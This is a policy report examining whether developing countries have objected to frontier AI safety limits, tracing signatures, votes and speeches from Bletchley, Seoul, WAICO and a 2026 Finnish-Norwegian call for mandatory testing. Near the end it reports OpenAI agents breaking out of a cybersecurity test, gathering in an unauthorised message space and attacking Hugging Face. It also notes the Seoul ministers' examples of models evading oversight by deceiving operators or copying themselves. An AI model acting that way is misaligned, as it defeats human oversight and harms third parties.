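# What developing countries have said about AI safety limits in international declarations and UN resolutions

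## The charge that AI safety rules lock out late developers, and how to test it

Since late 2023, governments have negotiated international declarations and United Nations resolutions on artificial intelligence. Some address the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and others address who benefits from AI. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and most governments that sign declarations and vote at the UN represent countries with no company near that level.

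A safety limit is a rule that would slow, test, license or forbid the development or release of frontier AI. One argument against such limits, the ladder-pulling charge, is that whatever their stated aim, they stop later developers from building what the leaders already have. The charge combines a prediction that the rules would shut countries out with a suggestion that the countries that come later are aggrieved. Nobody can check the prediction yet, because no worldwide rule of this kind is in force. The suggestion is easier to check, because governments' signatures, sponsorships, votes and speeches are on record, and we can see whether developing countries have made the charge there themselves.

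### From tariffs to training runs

The ladder metaphor comes from an argument about trade. After building up its industry behind protective tariffs, Britain urged free trade on Germany and the United States. The nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List compared this to a climber who reaches the top and kicks the ladder away.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) revived the image and applied it to the era of the World Trade Organization (WTO). By his account, Britain protected its industries heavily from 1721 until around 1860, and the United States had the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907 and copied foreign technology. Yet by 2002 rich countries were pressing poor ones to open their markets and enforce strong patents, often as a condition of financial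 help. Chang wanted the WTO rules rewritten so that developing countries could use tariffs and subsidies more actively. He also wanted looser patent laws and aid that didn't require every country to adopt the same policies. Most of these proposals ask for freedom to choose policies. A diplomatic text can ask for that freedom and for money in the same paragraph, but only the request for freedom relates to the charge of kicking away the ladder.

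In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) argued that tariffs accompanied growth in nineteenth-century America, but so did high literacy, secure property rights and a huge internal market. Irwin also objected that Chang looked only at countries that had succeeded, and compared this to a doctor who finds smokers among the long-lived and never checks the people who died young. Finally, Irwin argued that trade rules block much less than Chang supposed. Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets governments protect selected industries to promote development, and many governments choose not to because their past attempts went badly.

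Applied to AI, the ladder is the freedom to train and release larger and larger models without asking anyone's permission. The leading companies had that freedom as they grew. A licence requirement introduced later would burden developers still trying to catch up, while the leaders would have the lawyers and test teams to meet it. The analogy holds up reasonably well to this point, but Irwin's doubts apply here too. Freedom from regulation may not have been what mattered most, since frontier training also takes enormous amounts of capital, chips and electricity. A rule also can't shut out late developers unless it applies to them, and a threshold set at the frontier applies to the leaders first.

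Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes a limit that would restrain the leaders in AI rather than late developers. It urges India to rally other developing countries behind a global cap on computing power of 10^28 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^21 for running it. The training cap is 100,000 times what Indian language models used when the article appeared, which implies that they used roughly 10^23 operations. India would run short of money, energy, hardware and talent long before it reached the cap. The leaders would have to stop at the cap, at first for ten years, and everyone else could catch up. The article presents this as the inverse of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to forgo them. Whether a safety limit locks out late developers therefore depends a good deal on where the threshold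 is set and whether the leaders must obey it too.

### Who makes the charge about AI

The clearest statement of the charge comes from a summary of a 2026 essay by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras and the only Indian on the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The essay warned about the form that global regulation might take. Ajmal IAS Academy, a coaching site for India's civil service exam, summarised the danger as rich nations claiming that only they can handle advanced AI responsibly, "quietly locking poorer nations out of the best technology". The wording is the site's, but the substance is probably Ravindran's, because a second coaching site's summary describes the same fear. SuperKalam's *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations* warns of a "non-proliferation" regime that would confine AI development to a few powerful countries. Both summaries make the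 comparison with the nuclear treaty, and neither mentions List's ladder.

Ravindran objects to one possible design for the rules, in which a club of rich countries decides who counts as responsible, so the essay is poor support for the view that developing countries want no limits. According to SuperKalam, the same essay calls global governance crucial, because countries with little capacity to regulate could otherwise become "digital colonies". According to Ease My Prep, another exam site, it also calls for a globally agreed set of minimum regulations. Ravindran chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at India's 2026 summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which interviewed him.

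Milder, related concerns are more common than the charge itself. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes an "implicit narrative" that putting safety first may delay adoption and deprive poorer countries of some of AI's economic gains. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* says that countries with advanced AI industries fear misuse, while developing countries fear "missed use", meaning that AI never reaches their farms, clinics and schools. Someone with that fear could still accept a licence requirement for the world's ten largest models, and makes the ladder-pulling charge only when they blame the safety limit for the missed use.

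### The reply

The reply to be tested is that developing countries signed the safety texts and then asked for access (computing power, training, technology and a role in decisions), not freedom from limits. India signed the declarations of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. *AI and the Global South* (2026), published by the South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing-country governments, favours regulation that builds safeguards while promoting innovation. If that attitude is typical, the people who make the charge are speaking for governments that have not asked them to.

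Another reply often accompanies this one. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety brings economic benefits. They say that the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output, and that Kenya's mobile-money service M-PESA spread because people trusted it. In a shorter academic version, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between safety and innovation a false dichotomy. They may be right, but their argument concerns what developing countries ought to want and is not evidence of what those countries have said.

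The reply under test has a serious weakness, because governments give up so little by signing the texts. A government has little reason to protest against a limit that nobody has proposed to enforce. Older disputes show how developing countries protest when they have more to lose. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes several. Before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, many developing countries held that cutting emissions would hinder their growth, and India's prime minister told the conference that they needed space to grow within what remained of the world's carbon budget. The final agreement states that developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move in that direction. On drug patents, South Africa led a campaign to put public health above intellectual property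 while HIV/AIDS was killing large numbers of its people, and the African Group took the matter to the WTO body responsible for the patent rules.

So developing countries do object, by name and in plenary, when they think a rule will hold them back. Their silence on AI limits is weak evidence of their views, because for most of the time since 2023 no enforceable rule was under discussion. Abungu and colleagues had already asked what would happen if these countries adopted the narrative that highly capable AI is crucial to their development. Since a public proposal in September 2026 to slow frontier development, governments face that question far more directly than they did with any earlier declaration.

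### Four complaints that sound alike

A delegate who says "we will not be left behind" could mean any of four things.

The delegate could mean that the safety limit itself, whether a test, licence or cap, shuts out late developers. This is the strict form of the ladder-pulling charge, and the remedy is to drop the limit or exempt late developers from it.

The charge could also be aimed at a technology restriction, a measure that keeps a technology from particular countries, such as an export control on chips. Such controls do openly shut people out, but a country can face them without facing a safety limit, and vice versa. Criticism of export controls therefore doesn't show what the speaker thinks of safety limits.

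A third complaint from developing countries is that others write the rules without them. The Kubernein Initiative (2025) reported that seven rich countries take part in the prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of them. Including these countries in writing the rules would answer this complaint, but they might then argue for either stricter or looser limits.

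The last complaint is that developing countries cannot afford to comply with safety rules or to compete in AI. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* puts Africa's share of global data-centre capacity below 1%, though the continent has 18% of the world's population. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, adds that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy. Safety rules did not cause either problem, and repealing them all would not fix either one. Countries that make this complaint usually ask for capacity-building, which covers help with skills, institutions, data, computing power and infrastructure.

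A complaint about lacking money can be hard to tell apart from the strict charge that safety rules lock out late developers. Suppose a licence requires tests that cost fifty million dollars. A government that says it cannot pay is complaining about money, while one that says the price will keep its companies out of the market is making the strict charge. In a short speech, the two may differ by half a sentence. The workable test is whether the speaker says the limit itself excludes countries or their companies.

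### Whose words count, and how the UN records them

Here, a developing country means a member of the Group of 77 (G77), the UN negotiating bloc that developing countries founded in 1964. The bloc now has 134 members, according to PWOnlyIAS's *India’s Leadership in Shaping Equitable AI for the Global South*. It speaks as "the G77 and China" through a chair that rotates among its members. China needs separate treatment because it builds frontier models and so is a poor example of a late developer. Mexico and Türkiye are borderline cases because people often class them with developing countries, but neither belongs to the G77.

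Membership is political and only a rough guide to a country's wealth or skill. Abungu and colleagues note that Singapore, a member, ranked third in the Global AI Index in 2023. Its interests in frontier AI have little in common with Chad's.

The G77 agrees its statements by consensus, so one reluctant member can keep a sentence out. The group has long favoured this method, and Abungu and colleagues credit it with getting the UN's trade and development conference to adopt it too. Consensus makes the statements harder to interpret, because a view that forty members hold strongly can be left out if a few others dislike it.

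A UN General Assembly resolution starts as a draft from one or a few states, which other states can then co-sponsor. Co-sponsoring is a stronger show of support than letting a text pass, though states sometimes do it as a favour to the drafters or because a neighbour did. Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are non-binding recommendations.

If any state asks for a recorded vote, the tally shows which states voted yes, voted no, abstained or were absent. Otherwise, the Assembly adopts the text without a vote, leaving no record of how each state would have voted. People tend to call such results unanimous, which can overstate the agreement, because the delegations that didn't object may include strong supporters, some that never read the text, and some that disliked a paragraph but didn't want to object alone. Sponsors also soften their drafts beforehand so that nobody will call for a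 vote, which hides other objections. States can explain their positions after adoption, and these short statements are often the only place where their reservations appear.

### Four readings

Each signature, vote or speech gets one of four labels. The example sentences are invented.

| Reading | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Supports safety limits | "No company should release a model this powerful until an independent body has tested it." |
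| Supports them on conditions | "We will accept such testing once our own engineers have the training and computing power to take part in it." |
| Objects to them as exclusion | "A licence for large training runs protects the companies that did theirs before anyone needed a licence." |
| Says nothing about them | "AI must serve development, and we call on partners to invest in our data centres." |

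Many records will fall under the last label, including standalone requests for money and attacks on export controls. Bare calls for "safe and trustworthy AI" also belong there, because the phrase doesn't specify a rule that would slow, test, license or forbid anything. A record counts as conditional support only if the speaker ties the request to the limit; a paragraph on safety followed by one on funding is not enough. This strict reading of diplomatic prose will sometimes undercount both real sympathy for limits and veiled resentment of them.

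### How freely a state speaks

Some of these records reveal more than others about what a government thinks. From the freest to the most constrained, a reasonable order is:

1. A speech in the country's own name. The government picks the subject and the words.
2. A recorded vote, above all with an explanation. Others wrote the text, but the choice is public and a "no" is available.
3. Co-sponsorship of a draft. The state volunteers, usually for wording that somebody else chose.
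4. A signature on a summit declaration. The host leads the drafting, and staying out can look like a snub.
5. A bloc statement. The members have bargained over every line.
6. Adoption without a vote.

This order is a judgement, and one could reasonably swap the second and third places. It leaves out bargaining demands because opening positions mostly stay private and the final text shows only what survived negotiation. States can speak freely partly because a speech commits them to nothing. A vote against a powerful sponsor is more convincing because it can harm the country that casts it. Scholars such as Ravindran speak more freely than ambassadors, but they do not speak for a state.

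### Timeline

- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with 28 governments by Lawfare's count.
- March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, which the United States led.
- May 2024: South Korea and the UK hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- July 2024: The Assembly adopts a resolution on AI capacity-building, which China led.
- February and April 2025: The Paris summit turns towards innovation, and a summit in Kigali produces the Africa Declaration on AI.
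- July 2025: The BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issue a declaration on AI.
- August 2025: The Assembly sets up the Scientific Panel, to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue, for yearly talks.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, and over 80 countries endorse its non-binding declaration, as Civil Society reported.
- July 2026: Geneva hosts the first Global Dialogue, which Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, attended for a Nepali digital-rights group.
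- September 2026: The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies back a slowdown of frontier AI, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

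## Who signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and what they signed

The first two AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain and six months later in Seoul, produced several texts, and most of the developing countries that attended signed only some of them. Anyone who argues that developing countries have already accepted AI safety limits will probably start with these summits.

### Eleven developing countries at Bletchley

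*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 states and the European Union as "represented". Eleven of the 28 belong to the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China is also listed, as is Türkiye, one of the borderline cases.

The eleven G77 members that signed are a large share of the signatories but only about 8% of the G77. They are also unusual members. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria are among the world's most populous countries, while Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE are rich. Rwanda was the only signatory among the 46 states that the UN then classed as least developed. The African technology site Condia noted in *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* that those three were the continent's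 only signatories and that all ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI.

### What the eleven agreed to

The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control", which means systems that don't do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. This is strong language for a text that Kenya, Saudi Arabia, China and the United States all accepted. A government that saw talk of catastrophe as a pretext for holding it back would have had good reason to resist that paragraph, but all eleven agreed to it.

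The commitments are much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks, bring in more countries, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. Each would build its own "risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances and laws. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in a text of about two pages.

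The signatories place most of the responsibility for safety on companies, affirming that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" to ensure it through testing, evaluations and other measures. But they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities, and no passage obliges a government to make developers do so. None of the eleven countries had a company among the world's leaders at the time, so nearly all of them were agreeing that other countries' companies should be careful. The UAE came closest, with Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which builds large language models and was on the guest list.

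In a shorter passage on development, the signatories "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and close the development gap, but they name no donor, sum or date. Elsewhere they recognise that countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. A developing country could later quote that sentence against a strict licensing rule.

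Nothing in the Bletchley Declaration would slow, license or forbid the development or release of a model. It describes testing as a duty of developers and as something governments may include in their own policies, but no government promised to require it. On the strict definition, the Declaration therefore does not address safety limits. That reading is a little harsh, because the signatories accepted the main reason for such limits, that frontier models might be catastrophically dangerous. Accepting that reason did not, however, commit them to any particular rule later based on it.

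### The testing plan that ten of them did not join

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of leaders, from ten states and the EU, went further. They agreed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that developers and governments should assess the risks of new models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that the UK government issued as chair, records the agreement. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models built in their countries. The plan was voluntary, but it would count as a safety limit if a government made it compulsory.

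Singapore was the only G77 member among the ten. The other nine were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten said they would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", share test results with countries where a model was due for release if they could do so safely, and "look to" support testing capacity in developing countries. Ravindran's essay warned about this kind of club, but the tests applied to models from the members' own companies, so a start-up in Lagos or Jakarta would not have had to do anything.

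The plan counts as support for safety limits, but only from Singapore, a G77 country. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, had also chaired the first day's roundtable on losing control of AI. The UK government's notes on that discussion, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), include a suggestion that governments might need greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", and a caveat that restrictions would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. The notes summarise the whole group's discussion, so they are poor evidence of Singapore's own policy.

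Participants also discussed tougher measures that were not included in any signed text. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some proposed requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, with "gates" that a model must pass once it reached certain capabilities. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to turn voluntary commitments into law. Participants also raised developing countries' limited access to the technology needed to build AI, the danger of monopoly, and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Developing countries have a particular interest in open models because adapting one costs far less than training one from scratch.

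Some participants called access to data and computing power one of the "most critical enablers" of AI safety. That is the nearest anyone at Bletchley came to tying safety to access, and it might have been the start of support for safety limits on condition of access. The summary attributes none of these points to a country, so readers can't tell whether a minister from a developing country warned that safety limits would shut out latecomers.

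### Two lists at Seoul

The Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for developing countries. An Australian government page, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reprints both with their signatories.

National leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its signatories were the same ten states and the EU that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley, so Singapore was again the only G77 member. They supported national AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models and study their risks. They also supported a voluntary code of conduct for developers that came out of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies. They called for bridging "AI and digital divides between and within countries" and promised to include many kinds of stakeholders in talks on governance. Neither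 the Declaration nor its annex on safety science contains the phrase "developing countries". The annex set out a plan for an international research network "among key partners". Kenya joined the network at its launch in November 2024 as its only African member, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement. Ten of the 27 states belong to the G77: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE. Mexico, which is outside the G77, and New Zealand had not signed at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but signed neither Seoul text, though the EU signed on behalf of its members as a group, including Ireland. Of the eleven G77 members that signed at Bletchley,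 only Brazil dropped out, and no new G77 members joined.

In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its account of the Seoul summit, the UK government said that China attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. It did not mention Brazil. Brazil may have preferred to work through the UN; its president expressed a similar preference three weeks later but did not connect it with Seoul.

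| Text | G77 signatories | On frontier risk | On access | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 11 of 28 states | Catastrophic harm possible; no thresholds | Help with capacity "welcome" | Says nothing about limits |
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | Singapore, of 10 states | Tests before and after release | Possible help with testing skills | Supports limits |
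| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Singapore, of 10 states | Safety institutes; voluntary code | A call to bridge AI divides | Says nothing about limits |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 10 of 27 states | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | Capacity-building and joint research | Supports limits, weakly |

### Thresholds with a deadline, access without one

The Ministerial Statement goes further on frontier AI than the Bletchley Declaration because it introduces thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks. A model might give real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies,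 academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The ministers did not agree on what a government should do once a model crosses a threshold, which left governments free to do nothing. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's account that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe. Sixteen companies had made their own promises the day before, in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

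The ministers recognised that it was their role to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and to promote credible outside evaluation of models developed there that could pose severe risks. In 2024, this responsibility required almost nothing of countries such as Rwanda or the Philippines.

The criticism that safety limits pull up the ladder behind early developers could gain force later. A threshold based on what a model can do stays in place after the leading companies pass it, so a company in Nairobi might reach it ten years after one in San Francisco. By then the tests and safeguards might be cheap and standard, which would make the threshold easy to meet. But the early developers might instead own the best safeguards and charge for them, which would put later companies at the disadvantage critics predict. The ministers did not settle this,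 and the Statement contains no exemption for late developers and no promise of cheaper compliance. Ten developing countries signed it anyway, though it is unclear whether they had considered that a threshold might one day apply to their own companies.

The ministers used firmer verbs on access than on thresholds. They "plan" to identify thresholds, but are "committed" to promoting AI education, including through capacity-building. They also recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries to improve those countries' abilities in AI "design, development and utilization". Including design and development matters because a country that learns only to use AI must still buy it from others. The ministers also made a commitment on access to AI resources, but it is for small businesses, start-ups, universities and individuals, and is tied to respect for intellectual property.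 They set no sum or date for any of this, whereas the French summit was the target for the work on thresholds.

The Statement covers access and safety under separate headings, and the ministers did not make either depend on the other, so it doesn't count as conditional support. It counts as weak support for safety limits because its signatories accepted outside evaluation and agreed to work on thresholds. Someone who requires an actual rule could reasonably classify it as "says nothing" instead.

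### What the ministers said

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's minister of state for electronics and IT, made the remarks that fit the ladder-pulling charge least. He told the Bletchley plenary that governments had learned from social media what happens when they allow "innovation to get ahead of regulation". He said the result was toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, and that India did not want the same for AI. He also wanted a coalition of nations to steer the rules, rather than one or two countries, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). On the second day he summed up India's position as safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms, as IndiaAI (2023), a government website, reported. These remarks suggest that India did not resent regulation as such, but the regulation he argued for was mainly of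 harm to users online. He proposed no test or licence for frontier models, so on the strict reading the speech does not address safety limits.

Indonesia complained most openly. Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, proposed that all countries help draft summit communiqués, and thought more countries would attend if the summit became a global platform like UN and G20 meetings. Patria also asked for affirmative action to develop AI in poorer countries, for global companies to work with local ones, and for the transfer of AI technology, Indonesia's state news agency ANTARA (2023) reported. In another ANTARA (2023) report, Patria listed AI's dangers as biased algorithms, deepfakes, phishing, job losses and privacy, which had little to do with frontier models. Two months before the Seoul summit, Patria cited a World Economic Forum report and blamed the influence of Western values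 for perpetuating the AI divide and concentrating the benefits in parts of the Global North, according to Kumar (2024), in *Indonesia, Korea can bridge global AI divide, says deputy minister*. Patria did not blame safety rules for this divide in any of these remarks.

The three African ministers spoke mostly about catching up. They are quoted in a press release about aid, the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), which announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa during the summit, of which Britain would provide £38 million. Eliud Owalo of Kenya welcomed a partnership to ensure developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution". Paula Ingabire of Rwanda said that Africa had lagged in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked local production, and wanted Africans to produce AI as well as consume it. Bosun Tijani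 of Nigeria spoke of working with long-standing allies to build skills.

Ingabire said Africa fell behind because it lacked capacity, whereas a believer in the ladder-pulling charge would say that others held it back. But that explanation appeared in a donor's press release, where few ministers would criticize the donor. Tijani's speech at the summit is better evidence. Condia reported that the Nigerian minister called AI a historic opportunity and added that countries must ensure its "safe ethical and inclusive development", which favors safety but doesn't describe a rule.

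Brazil made its statements just before and just after the Seoul summit. In April 2024 its science minister, Luciana Santos, called for a "safety net" among countries of the Global South (G20, 2024), by which she meant cooperation against inequality, not AI safety. In June, President Lula told G7 leaders that AI should also have the face of the Global South, and that the world needed intergovernmental AI governance "in which all states have a seat", as Verdélio (2024) reported for the Brazilian state news agency. He was asking for more international governance of AI and for different people to run it.

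The public record from Seoul is less detailed. The UK government's closing account quotes only the British and South Korean ministers, so the signed Statement is the main evidence of the ten developing countries' positions.

### What an invited signature is worth

Britain chose who came to Bletchley. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said there would be about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). In an open letter, more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit a closed shop dominated by big technology companies (Computer Weekly, *AI Summit*).

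The day before the summit, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 27 governments as confirmed guests, or 28 with the host. The signatories were the same 28, except that Chile replaced New Zealand. Computer Weekly reported that every government in attendance signed, so a signature mostly shows who was invited. It also reported that the text came out in the summit's opening hours, so officials must have settled the wording before most ministers spoke.

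The guests also had reasons to sign that had little to do with frontier risk. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), described the signatories as "leading AI nations". This overstated the position of several of them, but it was welcome to governments trying to attract investment. The aid programme was on offer in the same week, though nothing suggests that Britain made it depend on a signature. Signing also committed a government to very little. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a Brazilian NGO, called the summits a kind of "diplomatic fair" with little formal structure behind them. No permanent body checked what signatories did next, so a government that disliked the Declaration could sign it and then ignore it.

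The signatures carry somewhat more weight after Seoul, where China attended but did not sign, so taking part did not oblige a government to sign. Ten developing countries could have done the same, but they signed a text that went further on frontier AI than the one they had signed six months earlier. Governments could evidently also complain without disrupting the summit, since Indonesia's minister at Bletchley thanked the hosts, criticised how they had drafted the communiqué and asked for technology. Objecting to safety limits would have been ruder but not unthinkable, although the Declaration contained no limits to object to.

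More than 120 G77 members were not invited to the two summits, so their absence is not evidence of either consent or refusal. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, later spoke of the "structural exclusion" of Global South countries from conversations about safety, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. His complaint was that these countries had too small a part in safety work, which is nearly the opposite of saying that safety work holds them back. Countries could join late, as New Zealand did when it added its name to the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. No developing country had done the same by the time the UK government updated its page the following February, and it is hard to know whether they were reluctant or had not been asked.

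## Declarations and organisations they joined from 2025 on

After Seoul, the summit series moved away from safety, and its titles changed too. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit. France hosted an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the emphasis turned towards innovation, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The shift began under a rich host, before India became the first G77 member to host, so it can't simply be put down to developing countries.

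More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, Civil Society reported, nearly three times the number at Bletchley. Such broad support for a non-binding text tells us little about where governments differ, so it is a weak test of the ladder-pulling charge. Two later texts are more useful for comparing developing countries, because only some of them supported each one. The first, a July 2026 agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai, is mostly about access. Finland and Norway launched the second, an appeal for mandatory tests of frontier models, two months later.

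### A Chinese organisation built around access

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, on the eve of China's annual AI conference there. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

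The Next Web listed the founders as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with ten African and twelve Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. China's state news agency, Xinhua, named Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Every African state belongs to the G77, as do Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan, so at least 16 of the 29 founders were G77 members, not counting China.

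Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. That brings the total to 37. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, all G77 members, signed at a meeting with a Chinese assistant foreign minister on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

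WAICO's aims are broad. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, more access to AI technologies and services, and promoting safe and ethical AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds technology exchanges, joint research and reducing inequalities in access. WAICO's founders included safety only as a general aim and said nothing about safety limits.

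Joining WAICO was a more significant step than signing a summit declaration because the organisation will have a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC noted that its leadership and governance were still unsettled, so members could still decide to work on testing or thresholds. They could equally use it to distribute Chinese models and cloud services.

At least 16 G77 members signed up on the first day to an organisation that promises technology, more than signed either safety text at Bletchley or Seoul. This is weak evidence for the ladder-pulling charge, because nobody asked them to choose between joining the organisation and signing a safety text. A poor country has obvious reasons to join a body that offers access, whatever it thinks about testing frontier models, and it may also want good relations with China. The founding also fits badly with the idea of latecomers banding together,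 because China runs the organisation and is not a latecomer.

Brazil's signature is the most interesting because in 2024 President Lula wanted intergovernmental AI governance in which every state had a seat. WAICO is intergovernmental, but it has only 37 members.

### Five developing countries ask for mandatory tests

The appeal from Finland and Norway followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. About 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message space and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an investigation described in Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

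On 21 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week, the two Nordic governments published their text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries it in full, with three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
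2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that no region lacks scientific skills or evaluators it can trust.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders backed the Call at launch. They came from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77:

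- Bahrain, through its foreign minister, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani
- Kenya, through President William Ruto
- Singapore, through Prime Minister Lawrence Wong
- South Africa, through President Cyril Ramaphosa
- the United Arab Emirates, through its foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan

Türkiye's foreign minister and Kazakhstan's president also signed. Kazakhstan is another borderline case because it is a middle-income country outside the G77. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later, and Perspektif counted 26 by 25 September, with France among the additions.

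The leaders want a test before every release, and an evaluation by someone other than the developer. This is much closer to a safety limit than anything that more than one G77 member signed at Bletchley or Seoul.

The leaders address the first request to companies, but only a government or a treaty can make testing mandatory for a company's rivals, and no leader promised a law. The third request is also weak, because the proposed institution would bring states together when a model crosses a threshold, but the text leaves open whether they would then stop anything. As Perspektif points out, the Call doesn't bring any of these duties into force.

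The Call also leaves out pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, presented the Call, he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). In the text, the leaders note only that scientists and executives are worried about the pace. Ruto and Ramaphosa therefore endorsed testing, but their signatures don't clearly show support for a slowdown.

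It is harder to tell whether their support was conditional. The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which links access to safety limits in a single sentence, as neither Seoul text did. But the Call does not delay testing until countries have access, and the leaders ask for no exemption for late developers. The Call is better read as plain support for safety limits, with a proviso about how governments should carry them out, though someone who gives the proviso more weight could reasonably call the support conditional. Either way, the five governments treated the AI divide as something to watch while imposing limits, and not as a reason to refuse them, which is how a government making the ladder-pulling charge would have treated it.

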